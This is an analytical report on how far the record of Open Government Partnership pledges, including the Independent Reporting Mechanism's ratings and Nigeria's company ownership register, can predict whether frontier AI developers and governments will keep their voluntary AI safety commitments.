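# Will voluntary AI safety commitments be kept? What the record of open government pledges predicts

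## Two kinds of voluntary pledge

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise, not required by law, to address the dangers of advanced AI. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have made several rounds of these promises since 2023, usually at a government's invitation, and governments have made some of their own. It is hard to judge from the record of AI commitments alone whether they will keep these promises, because that record covers little more than three years and many of the promises have no due date.

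Open government pledges have a longer record than AI safety commitments. Since 2011, members of the Open Government Partnership (OGP), a voluntary partnership of national and local governments, have published thousands of pledges on transparency, public participation and accountability. The partnership's Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) has checked whether governments did what they promised in more than 4,000 of them. The question is how much a forecaster can learn from these pledges about the AI ones.

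### How the Open Government Partnership works

Eight governments, including the United States, founded the Open Government Partnership (OGP) with leaders from civil society, according to the OGP. Civil society here means campaign groups, charities, research institutes and other organisations outside the state. Joining is voluntary, but a government must meet entry criteria, including a "Values Check" that measures how far civil society can operate without repression or interference.

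In 2021 the Open Government Partnership's *OGP Vital Signs*, a review of the partnership's first ten years, counted 78 countries and 76 local governments that had made more than 4,500 pledges. The partnership's *OGP Data Dashboard* showed 73 countries, 143 local members and 5,737 pledges on 9 July 2026. The two country totals are not directly comparable, because the dashboard omits members that have never submitted a plan and keeps inactive ones. Local governments account for most of the recent growth in membership but only 679 of the pledges, so the record consists overwhelmingly of pledges by national governments.

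Membership also changes for political reasons. According to the Open Government Partnership's *OGP Annual Report*, in the year to March 2026 Thailand joined, the United States and Israel left, and the partnership permanently suspended Georgia.

Members make their pledges in action plans, which are published sets of promises for a fixed period. A government is supposed to write its plan with civil society, a process the Open Government Partnership (OGP) calls co-creation. The OGP's *Updating OGP’s Action Framework to be Future Ready and Fit-for-Purpose* (2026) lists the minimum steps. The government holds a meeting with civil society, usually called a multi-stakeholder forum, at least every six months. It publishes a timetable two weeks before drafting begins, invites proposals, and then reports on how it considered them. For example, the UK government's *Participation in the Seventh UK National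 Action Plan for Open Government* (2026) describes a plan that officials and civil society began developing early in 2026.

Many countries have not followed these rules. The 2021 review found that fewer than half of the countries told participants what happened to their suggestions, and only half kept a public archive of proceedings and progress.

A finished pledge sets out a problem and a proposed solution, names the institution in charge, and gives milestones and dates. It also has to be verifiable, meaning specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the government kept it. In two recent pledges, Malawi promised to make companies that bid for public contracts disclose their real owners, and the Philippines promised independent, citizen-led monitoring of 800 local infrastructure projects worth $56 million. A plan typically contains up to about fifteen pledges.

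Plans traditionally ran for two years, and some later ones ran for four. On 4 February 2026, the OGP's Steering Committee made the fixed cycle optional. According to the Open Government Partnership's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a government may now submit pledges one at a time or in batches, and each pledge may last one to six years. The government may also extend, modify or drop a pledge partway through if its forum agrees. Since the shortest permitted pledge lasts a year, none that began under the new rules has yet come due. Almost every completion score therefore comes from the older system, in which a plan had a known end date and the IRM reported on what the government had done by then.

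The IRM has traditionally written three reports for each national plan: a Co-Creation Brief with advice before drafting, an Action Plan Review of the plan as written, and a Results Report on what happened. In these reports, it rates each pledge for ambition, completion and early results. In 2026 it stopped producing the first two reports for newly submitted plans while it redesigns its methods, but Results Reports continue. The IRM is independent of the governments it assesses, but not of the Open Government Partnership (OGP) as a whole. A panel of experts oversees it, and changes to its reports also need approval from the OGP's Steering Committee.

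A member that ignores the rules faces slow and mostly reputational penalties. Under the 2026 framework, a country with no active pledge for twelve months gets a notice. After two years its name goes on a public watch list, after three it loses its vote and its eligibility for awards, and after four it loses its membership. Separately, if the IRM finds a serious failure of process, such as having no space for dialogue with civil society, a subcommittee can place the country under review. A second consecutive failure brings probation, and a third normally brings expulsion.

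Neither track penalises a government for simply breaking some of its pledges. Making no progress on any pledge counts as a serious failure, but a government that completes one pledge out of fifteen and consults properly can stay in good standing. The previous rules were similar in that they penalised a country for failing to publish a new plan on time or for making no progress at all. The 2026 reform also cleared any bad procedural status that countries had under the old rules.

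Leaving is easier still. In the U.S. General Services Administration's *US Letter of Withdrawal Open Government Partnership* (2026), dated 15 January, the agency's head announced that the country was leaving "effective immediately". The Open Government Partnership's *GSA Response Letter* (2026) acknowledged the decision and described participation as having "always been optional". So fear of the OGP is unlikely to be the main reason a member government keeps a pledge. This is partly why the record is interesting for AI, where the formal penalties for breaking a voluntary promise are also weak or absent.

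### The AI pledges

Most AI safety commitments come from frontier AI developers, the companies building models that are among the most capable. Three sets of commitments matter most here.

- **The White House commitments (July 2023).** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden administration, in the summary by Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, to probe their models for dangers, protect the model files from theft, share safety findings with one another and publish more about what the models can and cannot do.
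- **The Seoul commitments (May 2024).** Developers agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how a company will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had added further signatories by February 2025.
- **The Paris Call (November 2026).** Governments and companies jointly promised, in the text of the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to share warnings of serious incidents, with developers also promising mechanisms to shut their models down.

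The list of Paris signatories is still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies and noted that the statement remained open to endorsements. A day later, the Dutch ministry's list had nine governments, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added, and nine companies, without Japan's Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, which is probably more important than the differences between the lists.

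Companies are still making new pledges. LaCasse reported on 4 December 2026, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed the ten Dumfries House Principles for responsible AI development, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

### Starting from a base rate

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which something happened. Forecasters start with it before considering what is special about the current case. The OGP's dashboard, which presents its averages as a benchmark, provides a base rate for OGP pledges. The IRM found that governments had substantially or fully carried out 57% of the pledges it assessed for completion. Someone who knows only that a government has made an OGP pledge could reasonably start at 57%.

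Details then move the number. The standard way to do this is to turn the probability into odds and multiply:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how common a trait is among pledges that governments completed, divided by how common it is among pledges they did not complete. If, to use an invented example, a dedicated budget were twice as common among completed pledges as among uncompleted ones, the starting odds of 57 to 43, or about 1.33 to 1, would double to about 2.65 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. A trait half as common among completed pledges would lower the forecast to 40%. These shifts are sizeable, but both forecasts still depend on the starting probability of 57%.

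It is hard to decide which pledges are comparable, because any pledge belongs to many groups at once. A promise by Malawi about company ownership is an OGP pledge, a national pledge, an anti-corruption pledge and a pledge by a low-income country, and each group may have its own completion rate. Narrower groups resemble the case more closely but contain fewer examples. For a safety promise by a frontier developer, the closest group is earlier safety promises by frontier developers, but there are few of these and they come from only a few firms. A firm that neglects one promise is probably more likely to neglect the next, so ten promises from one company provide less information than ten from ten companies.

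That is the case for looking at open government pledges, thousands of which have been assessed by a single body. It depends on the two kinds of pledge succeeding and failing for the same reasons, and some of those reasons do look general. A leader makes the promise in public, often at an international gathering, and gets credit that day. The work falls later to staff who may have had no part in the promise and who have other things to do. No court will enforce the promise. Priorities change and people leave. All of this applies whether the promise concerns a procurement database or a test for dangerous capabilities. If these are the usual reasons voluntary pledges fail, the government record should help predict whether AI pledges will be kept.

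### Why the comparison might fail

The chief doubt is that OGP pledges come from governments and concern openness, while most AI pledges come from competing companies and concern risk.

Competition can make a promise harder to keep. A ministry that publishes its contracts loses nothing to ministries in other countries, but a developer that holds back a model for another two months of testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and that rival may never have signed a pledge. The pressure would be strongest for promises that require a company to slow down, so an average from open government pledges could greatly overestimate how often companies keep those promises, while being about right for a promise to publish a document.

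The two kinds of pledge also differ in what they require. An openness pledge usually sets a task with a due date, such as putting a register of company owners online, and by that date the task is either done or not. Many AI pledges are standing duties, and some are conditional pledges, which require action only if a stated condition occurs, such as halting development if a risk threshold is crossed. A company can go for years without breaking a conditional pledge because the condition has not occurred, and those years are weak evidence of what it would do if the condition did occur.

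The arrangements for holding signatories to their promises also differ. An OGP pledge has dates, civil society partners who helped write it, and an assessor who will report on it. The Paris Call sets no dates for its signatories and creates no equivalent of the IRM. Developers that sign it agree to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so it is arguable whether a company that refused would have broken its word. Writing about the White House commitments in 2023, Ee and O'Brien said it was unclear how forceful such promises would be without legislation behind them.

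Some differences favour the companies. Governments lose elections and reorganise ministries, and some run out of money for a reform, while a wealthy company with stable leadership can have its staff publish a policy within weeks. The OGP's completion rate therefore should not automatically be lowered when applied to companies, and for some promises it may need to be raised. The comparison is much closer when the AI pledge comes from a government, as with the Paris Call's promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers.

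The size of these corrections depends on the evidence. The report starts with what counts as keeping a pledge, because a loose definition can make almost any signatory look reliable. It then covers the usual completion rate for open government pledges, the traits that raise or lower it, and the pledges that governments completed to little effect or later undid. Next come governments' own AI pledges and companies' record on their White House and Seoul commitments. The report ends with an estimate of how far the open government record applies to AI pledges, and with probabilities for the AI pledges that are still outstanding.

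## Deciding what counts as a kept pledge

The 57% base rate is for completion, one of five ratings that the IRM has traditionally given. The others cover whether an outsider could check the pledge, whether it concerned open government, how much it would change, and how much actually changed. A pledge can do well on one rating and badly on another, so a forecaster has to decide what "kept" means before using any of the numbers.

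A pledge by Nigeria shows how the ratings work. Corrupt officials and money launderers often register companies in other people's names. A register of beneficial owners exposes them by listing the people who really own or control each company. Nigeria promised to build one at an anti-corruption summit in London in May 2016. Nigerian law at the time provided no way to identify the people who controlled companies, according to *Enhancing beneficial ownership data collection and use in Nigeria* (Achonu and Ime, 2026). The government then put the promise into its first OGP action plan, for 2017–2019.

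### Rating the promise

The IRM makes three of its judgements from the text of the plan, before it knows what the government will do.

The assessment starts with whether the pledge is verifiable. Researchers using the 2017 edition of the Open Government Partnership's *IRM Procedures Manual* graded this on a four-step scale, from "none" for text with no measurable activity to "high" for clear activities and measurable deliverables. Later reports give a plain yes or no. Nigeria's pledge got a yes. It promised a specific thing and had six milestones, an end date of December 2019 and a lead agency, the Corporate Affairs Commission, which registers companies. But the IRM objected on the pledge's page, *Beneficial Ownership Register (NG0006)*, that one milestone promised "capacity building" without explaining it and another promised to spread ownership information without saying how.

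The next criterion is relevance, which a pledge meets if it would release more information, give the public more say in decisions or make officials more answerable. Putting a government service online does not qualify by itself, and neither does an internal disciplinary system that the public never sees. Nigeria's pledge qualified easily because the register would give the public new information about who owned companies.

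Then the IRM rates ambition, which it called "potential impact". It added this rating after the first large round of plans, when, according to the Open Government Partnership's 2021 review, more than half of the pledges would have had minimal effect even if governments had carried them out. Many promised cosmetic upgrades or redesigned websites, and governments had finished some of the work before the plan began. To rate ambition, a researcher applies a three-part test:

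1. Work out which problem the pledge is meant to solve, whether in society, the economy, politics or the environment.
2. Describe how things stand when the plan begins.
3. Judge how far the pledge would improve on that if the government did exactly what it wrote.

The answer goes on a scale. "None" means the pledge would leave the problem unchanged, and "minor" means a small step in the right direction. "Moderate" is stronger than it sounds, since it means a major step forward that is limited in scale or scope. "Transformative" means the reform could change business as usual across the policy area. The 2017 manual also had a "worsens" rating for pledges that would do harm.

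Civil society groups told the IRM that Nigeria's register would be transformative. The IRM rated it moderate, because the pledge mentioned "clear rules" on ownership but not the Companies and Allied Matters Act, which would have to change. Iyonu (2021), in *Nigeria Implementation Report 2017–2019*, found that work on the register had indeed paused while the necessary legislation went through parliament.

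### Rating the result

When the plan ends, the IRM rates completion as "not started", "limited", "substantial" or "complete", with separate codes for pledges that the government withdrew or that lack evidence. A pledge is "complete" only if the government finished every milestone. "Substantial" is much looser. Nigeria's second plan, for 2019–2022, included a pledge to pass a law on recovering stolen assets, and the government enacted it in May 2022. In the Open Government Partnership's *Results Report* (2023) on the plan, the IRM found no evidence for three of the pledge's other milestones, which covered progress reports and a framework for monitoring by civil society. It still rated completion as "substantial", and pledges like this one count towards the 57%.

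The IRM rated completion of the 2017–2019 company register as limited. The Corporate Affairs Commission had redesigned its annual returns form to collect ownership information and helped build a smaller register for oil, gas and mining companies under a different pledge. But the general register did not exist, and much of the other promised work depended on it.

The last rating, "Did it open government?", compares what the government does at the end of the plan with what it did at the start. The Open Government Partnership's 2017 manual defines five levels:

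- **Worsened:** the pledge made government less open.
- **Did not change:** government practice stayed the same.
- **Marginal:** there was some change, with a minor effect on openness.
- **Major:** government took a step forward that was limited in scope or scale.
- **Outstanding:** the reform transformed business as usual.

This rating is separate from completion because a government can do what it promised without changing much. The manual gives the example of an invented country that passes a law on access to public information, as it pledged to do. The pledge is complete, but its effect is marginal because the law contains broad exceptions and meets only the minimum European standard. The lowest level is for cases in which a government carries out its pledge and the public ends up with less access than before.

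Nigeria's register was rated "marginal". The government had made progress on the legal groundwork, but people still could not look up who owned most companies.

For several years the IRM also awarded stars to model pledges. Under the original rule, which Foti described in *Open Government Partnership (OGP) by the Numbers* (2014), a pledge had to be specific, relevant, at least moderately ambitious and at least substantially complete. In the first set of reports to award stars, 200 of 978 pledges earned one. In 2015 the IRM tightened the rule so that only pledges with transformative potential could qualify. Nigeria's register did not qualify under either version because its completion was limited. No other pledge in the 2017–2019 plan earned a star. Iyonu found that the government had substantially completed three of the plan's fourteen pledges and fully completed none.

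A pledge could earn a star without changing government practice. Nigeria's asset recovery pledge met the two hardest conditions for a star, transformative potential and substantial completion. Yet the IRM rated its effect as marginal because the government had barely begun to apply the new law. Starred pledges were therefore big promises that governments mostly carried out, but some may have achieved little.

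### What happened after the deadline

Nigeria replaced the Companies and Allied Matters Act in 2020. The new law gave the register its legal basis, but it came months after the pledge's end date, so it could not raise the ratings for the 2017–2019 plan.

The government repeated the pledge in its second plan. This time the IRM counted the law and rated the effect as major, even though the public still could not use the full register. Meanwhile, the Corporate Affairs Commission had added ownership details for about 350,000 companies to its existing search page, where people could view them for a small fee. The government carried the pledge into a third plan, for 2023–2025. Open Ownership's *Beyond the register* reports that the full register opened on 25 May 2023, with the aim of covering more than four million companies. In the Open Government Partnership's *Results Report* (2026) on that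 plan, the IRM found that enforcement agencies were using the data, and credited the register with helping Nigeria get off the "grey list" of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.

The Open Government Partnership's 2021 review used this case to warn that ratings at the end of a two-year plan are a "significant undercount" of results and misleading as a measure of the partnership's overall impact. That is fair, but how much it matters depends on the question. The IRM's rating was right for anyone asking in 2017 whether Nigeria would have a public register by the end of 2019, but wrong for anyone asking whether it would ever have one, because the register arrived nearly three and a half years late.

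The record includes some late results, because governments often carry unfinished pledges into their next plan. Nigeria did this with ten of the fourteen pledges in its first plan. The same reform can therefore be counted once as a failure and again as a success, so the share of reforms that eventually happen is probably higher than the share of pledges completed. A forecast about an AI pledge needs to specify a date, because a developer that publishes a promised safety policy six months late has missed its deadline without abandoning the promise.

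### How far to trust the ratings

The IRM has changed its scales several times. The current ones, in the Open Government Partnership's *Independent Reporting Mechanism Procedures Manual* (2025), are simpler than those of 2017.

| What the IRM rates | Open Government Partnership manual, 2017 | Open Government Partnership manual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | None, low, medium, high | No, yes |
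| Relevance | Which open government values apply | No, yes |
| Ambition | Worsens, none, minor, moderate, transformative | Unclear, modest, substantial |
| Completion | Not started, limited, substantial, complete | Not started, limited, substantial, complete |
| Effect | Worsened, did not change, marginal, major, outstanding | No notable results, moderate, significant |

The ambition ratings are the hardest to compare over time. Earlier OGP research found that the IRM became stricter about ambition after it tightened the rule for stars in 2015. Over the following years, the share of pledges rated moderate or transformative fell from 55% to 41%. At least some of that fall may come from stricter scoring rather than less ambitious pledges. However, OGP's 2021 review pointed out that the new rule for stars does not explain why moderate ratings also became rarer, and found that the overall decline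 was not statistically significant.

Two later changes made the ratings even harder to compare across years. In its 2018 reports, the IRM rated early results for only some pledges, so the 2021 review left that year out of its analysis. In 2021, the IRM also replaced its ambition scale. A pledge now has "substantial" potential only if it would produce binding changes across government, while a website, training course or pilot project is normally "modest". The word "moderate", which used to describe a major step forward on the ambition scale, now describes any meaningful positive result on the effect scale.

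The 2025 manual no longer has a rating for harm. Its lowest effect rating is for pledges with "little or no positive results", so a pledge that made government more secretive would presumably get the same rating as one that did nothing. That would be a serious gap in a scale for AI safety pledges, because a badly designed safety measure could make things worse, for instance by giving people false confidence in a model.

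The IRM also judges ambition against each country's starting point. According to the 2017 manual, the same pledge could get completely different ratings depending on which government made it. Publishing all public contracts might be transformative in a country that publishes none and minor in one that already publishes most of them. This is a sensible way to judge how far a government is stretching itself, but it makes the ratings a poor measure of how open governments are. It also penalises long, gradual reforms, since each two-year step can look minor. Rating AI companies the same way would favour those that are behind, because a first safety policy would score higher than a small improvement to a good one.

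Completion is the best of the five ratings to use as a base rate because it has changed least and requires the least judgement about what might have happened otherwise. Its four main levels were already in use in 2014, although the earliest reports applied them after only one year of a plan and so missed work that governments finished later.

Under the 2025 manual, the IRM does not assess a pledge any further if it is not verifiable, so the vaguest promises drop out instead of counting as failures. This makes little difference to the open government figures, because 96% of pledges were verifiable by the 2021 review, but it could make a large difference for AI. The Paris Call's promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" might never have received a completion rating. It would be a mistake to give such a promise a 57% chance of completion without first deciding what completing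 it would involve.

### Who does the rating

The IRM is a small operation. In the year to March 2026 it spent US$256,493 on everything except salaries, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Independent Reporting Mechanism Accountability Report 2025/26*. It produced 48 publications, including 24 Results Reports, at an average of about $5,300 each before staff pay. Besides its own staff, it relied on 80 outside researchers, expert reviewers, copyeditors and translators.

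Originally the IRM hired a researcher in each country and named that person on the report. For the report on Nigeria's first plan, Iyonu interviewed 17 people from government and civil society. The work was part-time. According to the 2017 manual, the IRM did not pay a full year's salary, and many researchers had other jobs, some of which could include advocacy. The IRM now draws its researchers from four regional pools. Researchers look for evidence in the government's online archive. If it is not there, they must try at least twice to reach the official responsible, using at least two means of communication.

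IRM staff and an outside expert review each draft. The government and members of the country's forum then have 21 days to comment, and the public has another 14. Governments can point out errors but cannot veto the findings.

Errors still get through. In its 2026 report on Nigeria, the Open Government Partnership wrote that almost all of the thirteen pledges had achieved moderate results, but a summary box on the same page showed only three with any early results. The report also gives the pledge on the company register two different numbers. Such errors matter little in an average over thousands of pledges, but they are a reason to read the text behind a rating before relying on a single case.

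Researchers, outside reviewers and members of the IRM's expert panel declare their interests every year. The IRM distinguishes actual conflicts of interest from potential ones, which might develop later, and perceived ones, where a reasonable person would doubt someone's judgement. The 2017 manual's examples of actual conflicts include a researcher who takes an active part in the country's Open Government Partnership (OGP) process or has close personal ties to an official running it. Under the OGP's 2025 manual, an actual conflict requires dismissal or makes the person ineligible for a contract, while the other kinds may need only safeguards. Practice seems more flexible. In 2025/26 the panel's ethics taskforce reviewed two cases and found a perceived conflict in each. In one, it also found an actual conflict over a single pledge. It handled both cases through what the OGP called "mitigating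 measures".

On 4 February 2026, the OGP's Steering Committee, which includes member governments, agreed to the IRM's pause in reviewing new plans and to the more flexible rules for pledges. The IRM had already commissioned a paper on its options, and in July it reported that the work was continuing and should finish by the end of 2026. Until then, governments can still ask for advice.

The pause in advance reviews could make it harder to test whether ambitious pledges fail more often. In those reviews, the IRM rates a pledge's verifiability, relevance and ambition before anyone knows how it will turn out. If the IRM rates the ambition of new pledges only after they end, its researchers will already know which ones succeeded, and a promise tends to look less ambitious once a government has fulfilled it.

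### Done, mattered, lasted

For any pledge, whether by a government or a company, it helps to keep three questions apart.

A pledge counts as kept if the signatory has substantially or fully carried it out by the promised date. The IRM measures completion the same way, so the 57% base rate applies directly. If a pledge has no date, as with much of the Paris Call, the forecaster has to choose one. A standing duty must be checked on that date, and a conditional pledge is really tested only if its condition occurs.

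The IRM's ambition rating is a prediction of whether a pledge will matter, and its effect rating is an early observation of whether it did. Neither measures whether people's lives improved, which the IRM was never set up to find out, as Foti made clear in 2014. A company could likewise publish a safety policy as promised without the policy ever changing a decision about a model. Outside researchers have scored companies on their White House commitments using their own rubric. A high score is evidence that a company did what it promised, but weaker evidence that its models are safer.

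The IRM has no rating for whether a pledge's results last. Its current top rating for effect requires a clear expectation that the change will endure, but that is a prediction made soon after the plan ends, and governments have later undone some of the pledges they completed. Nigeria's register has lasted so far. It was still running three years after its launch, when Open Ownership argued that the main challenge had shifted from building it to getting public institutions to use it routinely.

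## How often open government pledges are completed

The Open Government Partnership has published two completion rates for its members' pledges that differ by about ten percentage points. The 57% used so far comes from its dashboard. The rate in its 2021 review, which drew on nearly 200 national action plans submitted between 2012 and 2020, is about two-thirds. Both use the same definition of completion. Using the review's rate instead of the dashboard's raises a forecaster's starting odds that a pledge will be completed from about 1.3 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

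### Averaging plans or averaging pledges

Part of the gap probably comes from how the OGP calculated each figure. The dashboard figure is a share of all the pledges that the IRM assessed, so a government that made thirty pledges counts six times as much as one that made five. For the 2021 review, OGP staff calculated a completion rate for each plan and averaged the rates, using weights so that countries with many plans did not count more than countries with few. The review's summary gives the result as two-thirds "of all commitments", which is easy to misread as a share of pledges.

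Suppose one government completes all five of its pledges and another completes eight of its 20. The average completion rate per plan is 70%, the average of 100% and 40%. But together the governments completed only 13 of their 25 pledges, or 52%. The average per plan will be higher than the overall rate whenever governments with longer plans complete a smaller share of their pledges. Plans vary enough in length for this to matter. Spain's 2020 plan had 62 pledges, and Sweden's latest had four.

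The average per plan shows how a typical plan turns out, and a few very long plans can't dominate it. It is also less affected by the OGP's practice before 2014 of recording major milestones as separate pledges, which made some plans look longer than they were. The average per pledge gives the chance that a government completed a pledge picked at random from the whole record. Forecasters judging a single pledge usually need that figure, so 57% remains the better starting point. Two-thirds is a reasonable alternative for a pledge from a short plan.

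The two figures also cover different years. The dashboard includes recent plans, while the completion data in the 2021 review end with plans from 2017–18. Some of the gap could therefore reflect a real fall in completion since then, but the two averages alone don't show how much.

The completion rate stayed at about two-thirds from the 2013–14 plans to the end of the period reviewed, even though the number of topics in an average plan had more than doubled since the OGP's early days. This makes the rate more useful as a base rate, since it evidently doesn't depend on one unusual year. The OGP considered whether governments might be choosing easier pledges to complete more of them, but ambition declined slightly without an equal rise in completion.

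About half of the completed pledges were "substantially" complete and half were "fully" complete, with a small shift towards full completion in later years. Governments therefore finished about a third of their pledges, mostly finished another third, and did little or nothing on the rest. For a forecast that counts a pledge as kept only if the signatory has met every milestone, the open government record supports a starting point of about one in three.

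### What governments promised and what changed

In the latest plans that the 2021 review covered, nearly all pledges were verifiable and 93% were relevant to open government. The IRM rated 41% as ambitious, but most of those would have brought only "moderate" change, and 7% of all pledges were rated "transformative". These figures are also averages per plan.

Even fewer pledges brought strong early results, meaning that the IRM rated the change in government practice as major or outstanding. About one in five did so in each year's plans. In the latest plans with usable data, from 2016–17, about 1% of pledges were rated outstanding. These figures exclude reforms that came later, such as Nigeria's company register.

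The OGP was unsure whether a two-thirds completion rate was good enough and called the question subjective. A government can raise its rate by promising less. Because so few pledges were transformative, the OGP thought members should make more ambitious pledges, even if they then completed fewer.

### How many pledges are both ambitious and completed

The separate averages for ambition and completion do not show how often governments complete ambitious pledges. Imagine 100 pledges, of which 41 are ambitious and 67 end up completed. The number that are both could be as high as 41, if governments completed every ambitious pledge. It could also be as low as 8. Only 33 pledges failed, so even if every failure was an ambitious pledge, 8 of the 41 must have succeeded:

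41 + 67 − 100 = 8

If ambition and completion are unrelated, ambitious pledges succeed at the same rate as all the others, and the number that are both is about 27:

100 × 0.41 × 0.67 ≈ 27

In that case the 100 pledges divide up as follows.

| | Completed | Not completed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 27 | 14 | 41 |
| Less ambitious | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

At the low end of the range, 8, governments complete only 20% of their ambitious pledges and all of the easier ones. At the high end, 41, they complete all of their ambitious pledges and only 44% of the easier ones. Both cases are consistent with the two averages.

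The OGP found some evidence for the middle of the range. When its staff compared plans, they saw no clear relationship between the share of pledges that were ambitious and the share that governments completed. If the same holds for individual pledges, 27 is about right, and a forecaster should not lower a pledge's odds just because it is ambitious. But a comparison of whole plans might show no relationship even if governments were finishing the easy pledges in every plan and neglecting the ambitious ones.

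The number of pledges that are both ambitious and completed also depends on the completion rate. If 57 pledges are completed instead of 67, that number could be anything from 0 to 41, and would be about 23 if ambition and completion are unrelated.

Suppose 20 of the 100 pledges brought strong early results. Even if governments completed all 20, the other 47 of the 67 completed pledges did not bring such results. So at least about 70% of completed pledges had not brought about a major change by the end of the plan. These figures are rough because the averages for ambition, completion and results come from slightly different sets of plans.

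### Plans that ended recently

The Open Government Partnership lists 19 Results Reports that the IRM published between early March and early November 2026. The table below shows four of the plans they cover and an Irish plan that ended in 2023. Because only five plans were selected, one unusual plan can change the totals a great deal.

| Plan | Pledges | Substantially or fully completed | With early results |
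|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, 2023–2025 | 23 or 24 | 19 | 20 |
| Ireland, 2021–2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Kosovo, 2023–2025 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Sweden, 2023–2025 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Tunisia, 2023–2025 | 15 | 10 | 3 |

Together these governments completed 38 of about 60 pledges, or roughly 63%. The average completion rate per plan is about 67%. Both numbers are close to the longer record, but with only five plans, that is partly luck. Excluding Kosovo would raise the share of pledges completed above 75%.

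Sweden has the best completion score in the table, but a high score can reflect pledges that were easy to keep or unlikely to change much. Before Sweden carried out its plan, the IRM judged that none of the four pledges had substantial potential, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Sweden Action Plan Review 2023-2025* (2023). One pledge was to adopt the Open Data Charter, a set of principles for publishing government data. In the Open Government Partnership's *Sweden Results Report 2023–2025* (2026), the IRM dated the adoption to March 2023, two months before the government published its plan, although it cited an adoption letter from June. Even if the June date is right, the government had little left to do when it published the plan.

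A second Swedish pledge, on opening up data about public purchasing, was complete when the plan ended in June 2025 but had brought no notable results. The responsible agency had studied the problem and recommended further action. The government did not ask another agency for proposals for a national procurement database until March 2026.

The most successful of the four pledges was also the vaguest. Sweden promised to develop its work against corruption without specifying what it would do, because the government had not yet announced that it would write a new anti-corruption plan. The IRM rated the pledge's potential as "unclear". In July 2024 the government published a plan that took up seven of the nine points proposed by the Swedish branch of the campaign group Transparency International, and the IRM rated the results as significant, the top level on its current scale. This is only one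 case, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on ratings based on a promise's text.

At the other extreme, Kosovo completed one of its 13 pledges, for more transparent recruitment of senior officials, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Kosovo Results Report 2023-2025* (2026). Even for that pledge, the government did not publish how interview panels voted, which it had promised to do. The country had no functioning parliament for most of the period, which stalled the pledges that needed new laws. Some of the other 12 pledges produced results that a count of completed pledges leaves out. For example, the government added a section on grants to its online services portal, but the section covered only open calls for applications and did not show who received the money.

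Tunisia completed two-thirds of its pledges, the same as the long-run average per plan. In the Open Government Partnership's *Tunisia Results Report 2023-2025* (2026), the IRM found no notable results from 12 of the 15 pledges, because much of the work was technical and internal to government. The three exceptions included a relaunched website with detailed, up-to-date budget information. Tunisian officials did not respond to interview requests, so the IRM relied on documents and civil society, and its ratings for Tunisia deserve slightly less confidence than those for Sweden.

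The IRM counted 23 Colombian pledges in the Open Government Partnership's *Colombia Action Plan Review 2023-2025* (2024), while the Partnership's page on the country lists 24, so the government completed either 83% or 79% of them. It had done worse before, when the IRM found in the Partnership's *Colombia Results Report 2020-2022* that at least eight of 15 pledges were substantially or fully complete. A country's last score is evidently an imperfect guide to its next one. Colombia also had more pledges with early results than completed pledges, so at least one pledge changed something even though the government had not substantially carried it out.

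The Irish figures in the table come from the Open Government Partnership's *Ireland Results Report 2021-2023* (2024). Ireland has since finished another plan, with seven pledges. According to the Partnership's *Ireland* page, that plan significantly improved public access to government datasets and started other reforms, including one to diversify the candidates in local elections.

Other reports from 2026 show a similar spread. The Dominican Republic completed eight of its ten pledges for 2022–2024, and the Open Government Partnership described completion as high in Peru and Moldova but limited in Malta. Progress was limited in Panama too, largely because of a change of government.

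It is harder to tell whether ambition and results have changed since the 2021 review, because the IRM now uses different scales. The IRM found substantial potential in five of Colombia's 23 pledges and none of Sweden's four. The Open Government Partnership's *Ireland Action Plan Review 2023–2025* (2024) found it in one of Ireland's seven. Together, that is 18% of the pledges in the three plans, between the older figures of 7% for transformative pledges and 41% for all ambitious ones. If governments were about as ambitious as before, one would expect a share in that range, because the new "substantial" rating is stricter than the old "moderate".

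Nearly half of the pledges in the table produced some results. The older figure was much lower, at one in five, but it counted only major changes, whereas the new one counts any meaningful improvement. The IRM also rated two of Sweden's open data pledges jointly, so one set of improvements accounts for two of Sweden's three successes. Only one of the 37 pledges in the Irish, Kosovan, Swedish and Tunisian plans, Sweden's anti-corruption pledge, reached the top level of results.

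### Local governments

The record for towns, cities and regions is much more limited. Between 2017 and 2024, 107 local governments made 541 pledges, according to the Open Government Partnership's *2025 Local Report* (2025). About half of them were about public participation. Some achieved a good deal. San Pedro Garza García, a Mexican municipality, for example, built a chatbot through which residents sent 67,715 reports about public services in one year.

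But there is no reliable completion rate for these pledges. The IRM doesn't assess them one by one. Each local government is supposed to choose a monitoring body to judge independently whether it did what it promised. According to the Open Government Partnership's *Methodology* for the local report, these bodies had submitted more than 100 assessments of finished pledges, covering 36 governments, by 10 April 2025. Another 29 governments had plans that were due to end by 2024 but no such assessments. So results were missing for 45% of the governments that should have had them.

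A gap of that size leaves a wide range of overall rates possible. Suppose, for illustration, that the 36 governments with assessments completed 70% of their pledges, and that every government made the same number. The overall rate would be 39% if the other 29 completed none of their pledges and 83% if they completed all of them.

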